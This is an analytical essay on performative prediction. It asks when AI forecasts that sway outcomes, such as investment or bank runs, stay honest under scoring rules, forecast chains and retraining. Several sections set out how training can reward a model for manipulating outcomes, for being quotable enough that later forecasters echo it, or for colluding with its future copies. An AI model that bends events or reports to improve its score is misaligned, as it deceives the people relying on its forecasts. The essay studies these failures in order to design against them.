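The proof starts from a world in which every forecast comes exactly true, so that q(p) = p. Every forecast is then honest, but some score better than others. For any chosen probability, a strictly proper rule gives a better expected score either to every correct forecast above it or to every correct forecast below it. Under the Brier loss, for example, correct forecasts score better the closer they are to 0 or 1. Weakening the influence very slightly can make the chosen probability the only fixed point, and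 so the only honest forecast. Expected scores barely change, so the forecast that scored better before still does, although it is no longer quite true. The influence is now damped, since a change in the forecast always moves the true chance by less than the change itself. Damping therefore doesn't guarantee that the honest forecast scores best.

The second result concerns how often this happens. If nature draws the response function at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. For the Brier loss the reason fits in one line. At a best-scoring forecast between 0 and 1,

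p − q(p) = q′(p) × (p − ½)

where q′(p) is the slope of the response function, the rate at which the true chance rises with the forecast. The left side is the error. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or happens to be exactly ½, and a randomly drawn smooth function will almost never satisfy either condition at a fixed point.

The theorem's "almost never honest" covers errors of any size, including ones too small to matter, so it can sound worse than it is. The equation shows how the error depends on the strength of the influence. Suppose the wind farm's fixed point stays at 0.40 but investors care less about the forecast. With a slope of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the best-scoring forecast is 0.3875 and the error is about one percentage point. With a slope of 0.25, the forecast is 0.35 and the error is just under four points, so halving the original influence removes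 most of the dishonesty. As the slope rises further, the best-scoring forecast drops quickly, to 0.20 at a slope of 0.4 and to 0 at about 0.44.

Since p is always within ½ of ½, the same equation gives a ceiling of L/2 on the error, where L is the steepest slope of the response function. If L is below 1, the best-scoring forecast is at most L/(2 − 2L) from the fixed point. For the wind farm, these limits are 0.25 and 0.50, and the actual values are 0.20 and 0.40. In simulations with straight-line response functions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the worst cases reach the ceiling for slopes up to 0.5.

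Developers usually train language models on a logarithmic score, which behaves somewhat better than the Brier score. It gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0 for something that then happens, so no forecaster would risk publishing 0 for the wind farm. The best forecast under this score is about 0.18, and publishing it results in a true chance of about 0.29. The error can be at most about 0.22L, less than half the Brier limit, and the wind farm's 11-point error reaches that maximum.

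For questions with more than two answers, the researchers generated 1,000 random response functions over five outcomes and computed the best-scoring report for each. They abandoned 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. The error, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities, averaged 0.100 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. The best-scoring report was on average 0.152 away from the fixed point. They conclude that errors greater than 5 to 10% are common in this toy setting.

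How far that applies to real forecasts depends on how strongly the random functions respond. The paper's fitted line implies an average influence of about 0.56, slightly stronger than in the wind farm example. Experiments on voters found a much weaker influence, so the errors would probably be much smaller for elections, unless donors and party officials react far more strongly than voters do. Influence could plausibly reach 0.56 in a bank run or a funding round, where each participant's best move depends on what the others expect. In the simulations, error was less correlated with the strength of influence (0.31) than with how far the fixed point was from equal probabilities for all five outcomes (0.41). A forecaster has more to gain by influencing the outcome when the question already leans one way.

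### Grading against a later forecast

In a forecast chain, the result grades only the last forecast. The September forecast grades the August one, and this changes the incentive.

When forecasts have no influence, replacing the result with a later forecast is harmless only if the later forecast is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true probability on average, even if it is wrong every time. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) proved in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* that scoring a forecast by its squared difference from a substitute for the result rewards honesty if, and only if, the substitute is unbiased. They also scored 426 forecasters on 98 geopolitical questions against an adjusted average of the whole group's forecasts. These scores predicted who would be accurate on other questions almost as well as scores based on the real results.

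For the wind farm, suppose first that the September forecaster is honest and that only the August forecast affects investors. Some of the uncertainty about the project will disappear between August and September. Call the share that disappears s. In the earlier election example, the September news removed 0.06 of the original 0.24, so s was 0.25. The expected loss of the August forecast is now

(p − q)² + s × q(1 − q)

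because September's forecast scatters around the true chance less widely than the result does. The inaccuracy counts in full, but the uncertainty counts only in part, so making the event more predictable earns less. With q(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the best-scoring forecast is (0.4 − 0.6s)/(1 − s), or 0 where the formula would give a negative number.

| Share s resolved by September | Best-scoring August forecast | True chance afterwards | Its expected loss | Loss of the honest 0.40 |
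|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.115 | 0.120 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.147 | 0.160 |
| 1 (the result itself) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.240 |

If little news arrives before September, an honest August forecast is nearly optimal, and the gain from lying is so small that a noisy training process might not detect it. Once September's forecast resolves two thirds of the uncertainty, the best August forecast is 0, just as under direct grading. On this account, short links help keep forecasts honest, which supports Arun's proposal to use them.

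The last link in the chain lacks this protection, because the result grades the October forecast and s is therefore 1. If the model also publishes the October forecast, and investors go by the latest number, the October forecaster does best by publishing 0. A September forecaster who foresees this can also publish 0, for a loss of zero, while an honest 0.40 would give a loss of 0.16. The August forecaster then follows September's forecast. Because the October forecast is a biased substitute for the result, the condition that Witkowski and colleagues proved necessary no longer holds. The dishonesty spreads back to the start of the chain, however short the links are.

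This problem is more serious the more a late forecast can still change the outcome. By October most investors may have decided. If the slope has fallen to 0.1, the best-scoring October forecast is again within about a point of the truth, so earlier forecasts trained on it pick up little dishonesty. A developer could also withhold the October forecast until the deadline. The problem is worrying mainly when people can react up to the last moment, as in a bank run or a vote in parliament.

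### Adding up the whole chain

Even when later forecasts are honest, the dilution depends on the August forecaster minimizing only the loss on its own link, because the uncertainty that September's forecast leaves unresolved becomes loss on later links.

By Augenblick and Rabin's rule that expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, the losses of the August forecast and all the honest forecasts after it add up, on average, to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). That is exactly the loss from grading August directly against the result. Suppose s is 0.25 on the first link:

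| August forecast | Loss on its own link | Loss on all later links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (honest) | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast scores better than a forecast of 0 on its own link, but 0.04 worse over the whole chain, the same gap as under direct grading. Publishing 0 in August slightly worsens the model's immediate score but makes the job easier for every later forecaster.

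So the choice of whose losses count matters as much as the length of the links. The first column of losses applies to the myopic models Arun has in mind. The full incentive to manipulate would return if a developer trained each answer on the chain's total loss, or if the model cared about the scores of its later copies. Arun raises the related worry that a reward-seeking model might learn to collude with its future instances to make reward easier to get, but is unsure how serious this is, because it seems hard to shape the world just by answering the same question repeatedly.

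Caring only about one's own link creates a smaller problem. The loss on that link contains the term s × q(1 − q), which shrinks if the September forecaster learns less. If the August forecast seems to settle the matter and reporters stop following the project, s might fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The honest forecaster's loss then halves, from 0.12 to 0.06, although nobody knows more about the wind farm. Direct grading does not reward forecasters for keeping later forecasters uninformed.

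### When the later forecast repeats the earlier one

So far the September forecaster has judged the wind farm on fresh evidence. In the evidence route, it also absorbs the August number, from news stories or market prices. Let R be the forecast that the fresh evidence supports, and let w be the echo weight, the share of the September forecast that merely repeats August's. The September forecast is then (1 − w)R + wp, and the gap between the two forecasts is

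p − [(1 − w)R + wp] = (1 − w)(p − R)

The gap between the published forecast and the later one is the published forecast's real error multiplied by 1 − w, where w is the echo weight. Suppose the model publishes 0 in August, so that the true chance is 0.20, and no other news arrives. A September forecaster with an echo weight of 0.8 gives 0.04, so the August forecast appears to be off by 4 percentage points when it is really off by 20. Because the Brier loss squares the gap, the penalty falls from 0.04 to 0.0016, a twenty-fifth of what it should be.

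If w is the same for every forecast, the echo doesn't change which forecast scores best, because it multiplies every possible loss by the same factor, (1 − w)². The table of best-scoring forecasts for different values of s therefore still holds.

But a forecaster may be able to influence w. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the loss by 84%, whatever the forecast. That rewards anything that makes later readers repeat the number, such as a confident tone, a long and impressive explanation, or a figure that makes a good headline. Some of these would also come with more accurate forecasts, but the 84% reduction doesn't depend on accuracy.

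If some forecasts are more quotable than others, the best forecast does change. Suppose newspapers widely repeat a flat "this project will fail", a forecast of 0, giving it an echo weight of 0.8, while a hedged, honest forecast of 0.40 gets 0.5. With s at 0.25, the honest forecast had the lower loss on its own link, 0.06 against 0.08. After the echo, its loss is 0.06 × 0.25 = 0.015, while the loss from publishing 0 is 0.08 × 0.04 = 0.0032. The honest forecast's loss is now almost five times the false one's, even for a model that minimizes only the loss on its own link.

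No study has measured the echo weight in a forecast chain, and the closest evidence is mixed. The self-confirming drift that He and colleagues found suggests that earlier answers strongly influence later ones. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied a version of the same test, corrected for a statistical bias, to models that searched for good experimental conditions as results came in. It found no such drift, and the models seemed to replace most of their starting belief at the first step. However, both studies followed a model through one continuous task, whereas a September forecaster would read the August number.

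A model may respond differently to a published forecast if it recognises the forecast as its own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) tested how a model responds to advice after answering a question. When the researchers hid the model's earlier answer, to remove its tendency to stand by it, advice that contradicted the answer shifted the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have. Advice that agreed with the answer shifted it by almost exactly the right amount. A September forecaster that leans toward 0.20 and then reads an unsigned forecast of 0 might therefore give that forecast far too much weight.

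When the prompt included market prices, most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gave forecasts close to the market's, but less extreme ones when the market was almost certain. If they treated a published AI forecast the same way, their forecasts would be closer to a moderate published number than to a published 0, which is the opposite of the newspaper example. The paper tested 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones may behave differently.

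### Does grading the last forecast on the result remove the echo?

The obvious reply is that the last forecast in the chain is scored against the actual result. Suppose that the September forecast were the last one. It gives a probability of 0.04 when the true chance is 0.20, so its error would add 0.16² = 0.0256 to its expected loss. That is sixteen times the August forecaster's penalty of 0.0016. The later forecaster is penalized for the echo, so training gives it a good reason to stop echoing.

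This reply is largely right about empty repetition. If the August number adds nothing to the fresh evidence, the best echo weight is zero, and training on results pushes the later forecaster's weight toward zero. In a longer chain, this correction also has to start with the last forecaster and pass back through the earlier ones.

Yet training on results doesn't teach a forecaster to ignore published forecasts in general, because they're often informative. If the August forecast and the new evidence are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the most accurate September forecast gives each half the weight. On the market questions in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, repeating the crowd's estimate scored about 81.5 on an accuracy index whose maximum is 100. A model trained on results would learn to rely heavily on such an estimate, and if the crowd has absorbed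 the August forecast, that forecast would influence the September one through the crowd's estimate.

The echo also reduces the total penalty for an error across the chain. If the model publishes 0 and the September forecaster corrects it fully, the error adds 0.04 to the loss. If the later forecasters correct it gradually, publishing 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 before the result arrives, each of the four links is off by only 0.05, and the error adds 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01. The total is smaller because squaring penalizes one large correction more than several small ones. With an echo, the chain's losses therefore no longer add up to the loss from direct grading, and even a developer who counts every link will see too small a penalty.

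Suppose training on results works perfectly even so. The September forecaster learns that projects with a published forecast of 0 succeed one time in five, so it reports 0.20 when it sees a 0. The echo weight is now zero, and the August forecaster receives the full penalty for its inaccuracy. But making the project's failure more predictable still improves its score. If September's forecast resolves half of the uncertainty, the best August forecast is still 0.20, which gives the wind farm a 0.30 chance of success instead of the 0.40 chance an honest forecast would have given it.

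## Where do forecasts settle when training is repeated?

A forecaster with exact knowledge of how investors react would publish 0 for the wind farm, because that forecast scores best. A developer who only retrains a model on the latest results may never get it to publish 0, because each batch of results reflects the model's previous forecasts. After retraining, the model publishes new forecasts, people react to those, and the next results are different again.

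Suppose there are many projects like the wind farm, each with q(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The model starts with a forecast of 0.30, which is correct as long as nobody reads it. The developer publishes it, and 35% of the projects find investors. After retraining on those results, the model forecasts 0.35. Then 37.5% succeed, so the next forecast is 0.375, then 0.3875, and so on toward the fixed point of 0.40. The remaining error halves each round, because a change in the forecast moves the true chance by half as much. The forecasts never move toward 0, because each round of training only fits past results, which the new forecast can't change.

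### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a general theory of this loop. One of its examples is a bank that predicts which borrowers will default and charges the risky ones more interest, which makes them more likely to default. The theory uses a distribution map, D(θ), to describe the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. For the wind farm, θ is the forecast p, and under D(p), success has probability q(p).

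A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that this model produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss once its own influence counts. With ℓ for the loss and z for the data, the two conditions are

θ_stable minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_stable)

θ_optimal minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ)

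The definitions of stable and optimal forecasts differ only in whether the data change as θ varies. For the wind farm, the stable forecast is 0.40 and the optimal one is 0. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point, so if retraining converges, it converges to an honest forecast.

A capable model might go through the same loop before it publishes anything. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an AI that has learned only to match its forecast to its beliefs about the world, which take that forecast into account. It would have to adjust one to the other until they agreed, which can happen only at a fixed point.

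### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if three quantities are in the right proportion:

- The sensitivity ε limits people's reactions. If the parameters move by some distance, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times as much.
- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change.
- The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward, so that one setting is clearly the best.

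Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, every starting point leads to the same stable model, and the distance to that model shrinks by at least a constant factor per round.

For a single probability and the Brier loss, β and γ are both 2 and cancel out. The sensitivity is the steepest slope of the response function, so the condition is that this slope is below 1, meaning that any change in the forecast changes the true chance by a smaller amount. The wind farm meets this condition because its slope is 0.5.

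The same paper also gives an upper bound on the distance between stable and optimal models, much as Oesterheld and colleagues do for forecasts. In most machine learning, a developer would prefer the optimal model to a stable one with higher loss, but a developer who wants honest forecasts would prefer the stable one.

For each of the three conditions, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which it fails and retraining never settles. When the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, the best setting always lies at one end of the allowed range, and even a tiny influence can make retraining alternate between the two ends forever. Abrupt reactions are a more likely problem for forecasts. In one of their examples, an event is certain if the forecast is below ½ and impossible otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Forecasts for the bridge that a city closes to trucks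 once the forecast reaches 0.5 likewise alternate between 0.7 and 0.1.

Forecasts that people react against can overshoot without any abrupt change. In the hospital example, where q(p) = 0.60 − 0.5p, retraining from 0.60 gives 0.30, then 0.45, then 0.375, and the swings die out around 0.40. If the slope were −1.2, each swing would be larger than the one before. The developer could fix this by moving the forecast only a share a of the way toward the latest results in each round, which multiplies its distance from the fixed point by 1 − a(1 − slope). With a slope of −1.2 and a = 0.5, the multiplier is −0.1, and the forecast settles almost at once. If the slope is above 1, the multiplier is above 1 for every a, so smaller steps only slow the drift away from the fixed point.

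Gentle training may also stop converging as more forecasters join. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study forecasters who predict the same quantity and each push it away from their own prediction, as hedge funds might when they trade on price forecasts. If the forecasters learn slowly enough for their combined influence, they converge to the stable point. But for any fixed learning speed, there are cases in which enough combined influence makes the forecasts chaotic, so that paths from two nearly identical starting points repeatedly come close together and move apart. Each new forecaster adds influence, so a market that was converging can become unpredictable without anyone changing their method. A single forecaster with enough influence can have the same effect.

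### How an echo slows the correction

In the wind farm example so far, the results graded the forecast. In a forecast chain, a later forecast does, and part of it may merely repeat the earlier one. With an echo weight w, the later forecast is (1 − w)q(p) + wp on average. If training moves the early forecast to that value, the share of the error left after each round is

w + (1 − w) × slope

For the wind farm, this is 0.5 without an echo and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 with an echo weight of 0.8.

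| Round | Forecast without an echo | Forecast with an echo weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.319 |
| 4 | 0.394 | 0.334 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.365 |
| 22 | 0.400 | 0.390 |

The forecasts in both columns converge to 0.40, because an echo weight below 1 doesn't change which forecasts are fixed points. But the forecast takes 4 rounds to come within one percentage point of 0.40 without the echo, and 22 rounds with it. If a round takes a month, 22 rounds take almost two years, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

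The echo also makes the remaining error look smaller, so a developer who stopped training once successive forecasts agreed to within a point would stop at the start, at 0.30.

When people react against the forecast, an echo can help because it has the same effect as gentler training. In the hospital example, an echo weight of one third would cancel the overshoot and bring the forecast to 0.40 in one round.

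The closest published parallel is in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), which considers a language model that a developer repeatedly retrains on a mixture of real text and text from the model's previous version. If the previous version supplies a share λ of the text, each round multiplies the model's error by λ. This matches the echo formula when the forecast has no influence on the event and the slope is zero.

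Hardt also considers a fresh share that varies between rounds. The error eventually disappears only if the sum of the fresh shares over all rounds grows without limit. If the fresh share started at 50% and halved each round, about 29% of the original error would remain forever. This could happen in a chain of forecasts if later forecasters relied more and more on published AI forecasts.

Keeping all the old data slows the process much more. If every round adds 20% real and 80% generated text to a growing pool, the error eventually shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power −0.2. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes 100,000 times as many rounds. These calculations assume unlimited data and perfect training in each round, so they describe the effect of the data mix, not the observed behavior of any real model.

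### A bank run with two resting places

In the wind farm example, the starting point affects only how long retraining takes. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which it decides the outcome. A newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The true chance of a run after a forecast p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

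The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points, and an honest forecaster could publish any of them. The slope of the response is 0.4 at 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9. Retraining therefore moves nearby forecasts toward 0.1 and 0.9, where the slope is below 1, and away from 0.6, where it is above 1.

| Round | Starting at 0.55 | Starting at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
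| 5 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

Repeated training moves any starting forecast below 0.6 to a 10% risk of a run, and any starting forecast above 0.6 to a 90% risk. Depositors are much safer in the first case, but the training loss is the same in both. When a forecast p equals the true probability, its expected Brier loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. Both models would also look accurate, since about 10% of the banks would fail after forecasts of 0.10 and about 90% after forecasts of 0.90.

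When the forecast is near 0.6, retraining is expected to change it so little that random variation in the data can determine where it settles. Suppose the forecast is 0.57 and the developer retrains on 100 such banks. The true chance of a run is 0.563, but the share of banks that have runs will exceed 60% about one time in five, and further retraining would then tend to raise the forecast to 0.90.

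A bias in the model could do the same. A lean toward yes as large as those Spiro found would raise the model's starting forecast from 0.55 to above 0.6 if it were asked whether the bank will suffer a run. If it were asked whether the bank will avoid a run, the same lean would lower its forecast of a run. The wording of the question might then determine whether the bank suffers one.

An echo doesn't change where each starting forecast ends up, because it shortens each step without reversing it. A forecast below 0.6 still goes down. With an echo weight of 0.8, however, 88% of the error near 0.1 would remain after each round instead of 40%, so a bank would spend much longer under a needlessly alarming forecast.

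### Stable mixtures when reactions are abrupt

The bridge example has no fixed point, so retraining never settles on one model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring only a stable mixture, which is a set of models from which the developer picks one at random each time. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced.

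They prove that a large class of training methods yields such mixtures, no matter how people react to the forecasts. The loss must have an upper limit, and the method must be a no-regret algorithm, meaning that over many rounds its average loss is no worse than that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. The mixture consists of the models from all the rounds, in equal shares.

The proof splits the advantage of any rival model into two parts. One is luck in the sampled results, which averages to zero because each result is a fair draw from the data the current model produces. The other is the regret, which shrinks by assumption. For a single probability, retraining on all past results is a no-regret method under the Brier loss, and a rival's expected advantage is at most 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000.

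Retraining the bridge forecast on all past results, instead of only the latest, makes it hover around 0.5. When the forecast is below 0.5, the city leaves the bridge open, and the 0.7 failure rate raises the next forecast. When the forecast reaches 0.5, the city closes the bridge to trucks, and the 0.1 failure rate lowers the next one. The forecast is below 0.5 in about two thirds of the rounds and at or above 0.5 in the rest, which gives an average failure rate of 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.5.

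The mixture is stable, because no fixed number fits those results better than 0.5. But each forecast in it is badly wrong, since the true chance is always either 0.7 or 0.1. For someone deciding whether to drive across the bridge, a stable mixture is a much weaker assurance than a fixed point. Such thresholds are common. Farina and Perdomo point to public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff are much more likely to graduate than those just above it, because schools often use such a cutoff to decide who gets extra help.

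The paper also explains why a developer might have to accept a mixture even when a single stable model exists. It reports a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that when influence is too strong for the convergence theorem to apply, finding such a model is as hard as a class of problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium in a game. Computer scientists generally believe these problems have no fast general solution.

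This difficulty disappears when a model forecasts one probability at a time. If the response function is continuous, a developer can publish 0.5, see whether the event then happens more or less often than that, and keep halving the range in which a fixed point must lie. With enough events per round, seven rounds locate a fixed point to within 0.01, however steep the response, though the forecasts published along the way would probably be wrong. The difficulty matters when a model forecasts many connected events at once, so that each forecast affects the chances of the other events.

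### What survives strong influence

Hardt shows that retraining can recover something useful even when a model's influence is very strong, as long as part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. He calls this part the stable signal. In his example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions, which increases their watch time. The stable signal is the video's quality. Average watch time is the signal plus β times the prediction. If β is 1 or more, plain retraining never settles.

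Hardt's remedy is to add a penalty for large predictions, δ times the square of the prediction. Retraining then converges whenever β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. For example, if β is 1.5, δ is 1, and the signal is 1 minute for one video and 2 minutes for another, the predictions settle at 2 and 4 minutes, while people watch for 4 and 8. The ranking is right, but both predictions are half the true watch time. Hardt acknowledges this limit, writing that what survives "aren't absolute numbers" but the ranking.

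This is enough for a platform that only needs to rank videos. But a probability forecast has to be numerically accurate, and the penalty makes it wrong even when the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. With δ at 1, the forecast with the best expected score for an event with a true chance of 0.40 would be 0.20. Oesterheld and colleagues reject such penalties because they would make the scoring rule improper.

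The result also covers fewer cases of strong influence on probabilities than it seems to. If the true chance is a straight-line function of the forecast and has to stay between 0 and 1, its slope must be between -1 and 1. Stronger influence requires a curved response, as in the bank run. Hardt extends the basic calculation to some curved responses using log-odds, but works out the penalty only for squared loss.

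Another of his results could be more useful to a forecaster. When the response is a straight line, two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate where the forecasts will settle. The wind farm forecasts 0.30, 0.35 and 0.375 rise by 0.05 and then by 0.025, so each step is half the previous one. The remaining steps must add up to 0.025, so the developer can publish 0.40 straight away. This also works with an echo, even if the developer doesn't know the echo weight. For example, the same calculation gives 0.40 for the forecasts 0.30, 0.31 and 0.319.

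The shortcut is sensitive to noise and curvature. With 1,000 projects per round, chance would typically move the observed success rate by 0.015, which is large compared with a step of 0.025. In the bank-run example, applying the shortcut to the first steps from 0.55 would give about 0.60, the fixed point that ordinary retraining moves away from. That forecast would be accurate, but any later retraining on noisy results would push it toward 0.10 or 0.90.

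### What carries over to a forecast chain

All of these theorems assume that forecasts are graded on outcomes, but in a forecast chain the model that makes the forecasts also supplies most of the grades. If the developer froze the later forecaster, its forecast could take the place of the outcome. With echo weight w, the slope would then be w + (1 − w) times the original slope, which is below 1 whenever the original slope is between −1 and 1 and w is below 1. The convergence result therefore holds for one link with a frozen grader.

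Training all the links together adds a delay. Suppose investors react only to the August forecast, there is no echo, and each round moves every forecast to the value it was graded against in the previous round. All three forecasts start at 0.30. In the first round, only the October forecast rises to 0.35, because it is the only one graded against the results. The September forecast follows in the second round and the August forecast in the third. The error in the August forecast therefore halves every three rounds instead of every round.

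This chain still converges to 0.40, but it fails the condition of Perdomo and colleagues. If the September forecast moves by one point, the target for August also moves by one point, so the sensitivity is at least 1. Their condition is sufficient for convergence but not always necessary.

It also matters whether the developer grades each link separately or adds up the losses. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that the guarantee for mixtures no longer holds when a model makes several decisions in a row and they affect the situations it faces later.

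Mandal's counterexample is a sequence of stages, each with one safe and one risky action. Whichever action the current policy slightly favours becomes the risky one. In the extreme version with two stages, the risky action always ends the run, so a policy that chooses almost at random at each stage survives a quarter of the time. If half of the policies in the mixture favour each action, a rival that always chose the same action would survive half of the time, because that action is safe in half of the cases. The mixture is therefore not stable against this rival, although no small change to the policy would help. With only one stage, both survive half of the time, so the rival has no advantage. Mandal proves that with two or more stages, no mixture is fully stable in this example.

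This result doesn't apply to an August forecast that the developer grades only against September's, because that is a one-stage decision. If the developer instead trains the model on the chain's total loss, the decision has several stages, because the August forecast can also change the conditions under which the model makes its September forecast. Stability is then guaranteed only against small changes, unless the model's influence on what happens next is limited. Even with that limit, a gap can remain that grows with the influence. This is another reason to grade links separately, besides the stronger incentive to manipulate that the total loss creates.

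Real language models fit the assumptions less well than the examples do. The Brier loss has an upper limit, as Farina and Perdomo require, but the logarithmic score has none unless the developer keeps forecasts away from 0 and 1. The Brier loss is also strongly convex in the forecast, but not in the parameters that produce it, even for a simple linear model, as Farina and Perdomo point out. For a neural network, it isn't even convex in the parameters. The convergence theorem therefore describes a model that can adjust each forecast freely, whereas training a language model on one kind of question also changes its answers to others.

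People's reactions may also change. If investors came to trust the model more, so that q(p) became 0.2 + 0.7p, the fixed point for the wind farm would move from 0.40 to 0.67. Hardt shows that with straight-line responses, the effect of the starting forecast still fades with retraining when reactions keep changing, as long as the slope stays below 1 by some margin. Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee to reactions that depend on the whole history of published forecasts. Under either result, the current forecast can still be wrong. With a slope of 0.7 and no echo, 70% of the error remains after each round, so a model that had settled at 0.40 would need ten rounds to come within one percentage point of the new fixed point, and investors' reactions might change again before then.

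## When would a model learn to influence outcomes through its forecasts?

Publishing a forecast p for the wind farm makes the true chance 0.2 + 0.5p, so the honest forecast is 0.40, but the best-scoring one is 0. Retraining on past results leads to 0.40. Other kinds of training lead toward 0, even with the same scoring rule and the same projects, because they use the score differently to change the model.

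### Gradient training on observed outcomes

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. After each example, the training program calculates how a slightly different output would have changed the loss, then adjusts the model's weights to lower it. For a forecast p and a result y, the Brier loss (p − y)² has a slope of 2(p − y). The calculation treats y as fixed, because by then the project has either found investors or failed.

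Suppose the model publishes 0.40. The slope is −1.2 for the 40% of projects that succeed and 0.8 for the 60% that fail, which averages 0.4 × (−1.2) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Training therefore leaves the forecast at 0.40, although 0.38 would have scored better. To discover that, the program would need the slope of the expected loss, including the change in the true chance q(p):

2(p − q(p)) + q′(p)(1 − 2p)

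Gradient training on results uses only the first term. The second term is the gain or loss from influencing the event. At a forecast of 0.40, it equals 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which would push the forecast down if training included it.

A training rule that leaves out the second term has a stop-gradient. Abram Demski used the idea in *Partial Agency* (2019) to describe a player in a game who picks the best action but ignores that other players know the strategy and respond to it. Treutlein and Hudson applied it to forecasting in a 2023 post on the AI Alignment Forum. They show that under a strictly proper scoring rule, the average update is zero at every fixed point and nowhere else, unless the rule is locally so flat that it barely penalizes an error. Such training can therefore settle only at fixed points. If the steps are small enough, it settles at a nearby fixed point where the response function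 has a slope below 1.

Such a model still affects the world. In the bank-run example, it could settle on a forecast of 90% risk because of its starting point, not because that forecast earned a better score.

### Why reinforcement learning is different

A language model that forecasts usually reasons in text and then writes a number. The training program can't adjust a written "0.40" slightly and trace the effect back to the weights, as it can with a numerical output. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, often a policy gradient method. The model writes an answer and receives a reward. The program then makes that answer more likely if the reward was above a baseline, such as the average reward, and less likely if it was below.

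Treutlein and Hudson warn that a policy gradient can optimize a forecast's influence on the outcome as well as its accuracy, because the method only compares the rewards that followed different answers. Suppose the model publishes 0.30 for half of a large set of projects and 0.40 for the other half. After a forecast of 0.30, 35% of the projects succeed and the average loss is 0.23. After 0.40, 40% succeed and the average loss is 0.24. Training therefore makes 0.30 more likely, even though 0.40 matched the success rate exactly. Later, 0.20 will have a lower loss than 0.30, and the loss will keep falling as the forecast approaches 0.

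If the model writes p with probability π(p), and the expected loss after publishing p is L(p), the average update lowers the sum of π(p) × L(p) over all possible answers. L(p) includes the forecast's influence because it is calculated with the true chance q(p).

The same problem arises if the program learns a loss for each possible forecast and the model then picks the forecast with the lowest loss. With enough trials, the learned losses would include each forecast's influence on the outcome, so the model would publish 0 for the wind farm. Treutlein and Hudson add that choosing among training setups can have this effect even if each setup uses a stop-gradient. A developer who tries twenty setups and keeps the one with the lowest loss in deployment favors setups whose models make events more predictable.

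In practice, the gap of 0.01 in average loss would be hard to detect. Losses vary so much between projects that the developer would need about 1,800 projects at each of the two forecasts before the gap was twice its standard error. Reinforcement learning can change a model without a statistically significant difference, but with a few hundred published forecasts, luck would probably affect what the model learned more than the forecasts' influence on outcomes would. A large gap, such as the one between forecasting 0 and forecasting 0.40, is much easier to learn from, but a model that starts out honest may never try forecasting 0.

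### Which answers the training compares

The danger also depends on whether the answers being compared are graded against the same result. Developers often sample several answers to the same question and use their average reward as the baseline. But they can publish only one as the model's forecast, and the event happens only once. For example, if the model writes both 0.30 and 0.40 for the same project, the developer might publish one at random and grade both against the result.

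| Published forecast | True chance | Expected loss of 0.30 | Expected loss of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average | | 0.24 | 0.235 |

Now the honest forecast does better. Publishing 0.30 still makes failure more likely, but that helps both answers, so neither gains an advantage. If the sampled answers are close together, the influence cancels almost completely and training settles near the fixed point. Grading only the unpublished answers would remove the incentive altogether, because those answers can't have affected the result. Treutlein and Hudson mention an existing method of this kind, decoupled approval, which samples the action a system takes independently of the action it asks a person to rate.

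So if the baseline comes from other answers to the same question, a policy gradient is less dangerous for published forecasts than the general warning suggests. The full danger remains if the baseline is an average over many different questions.

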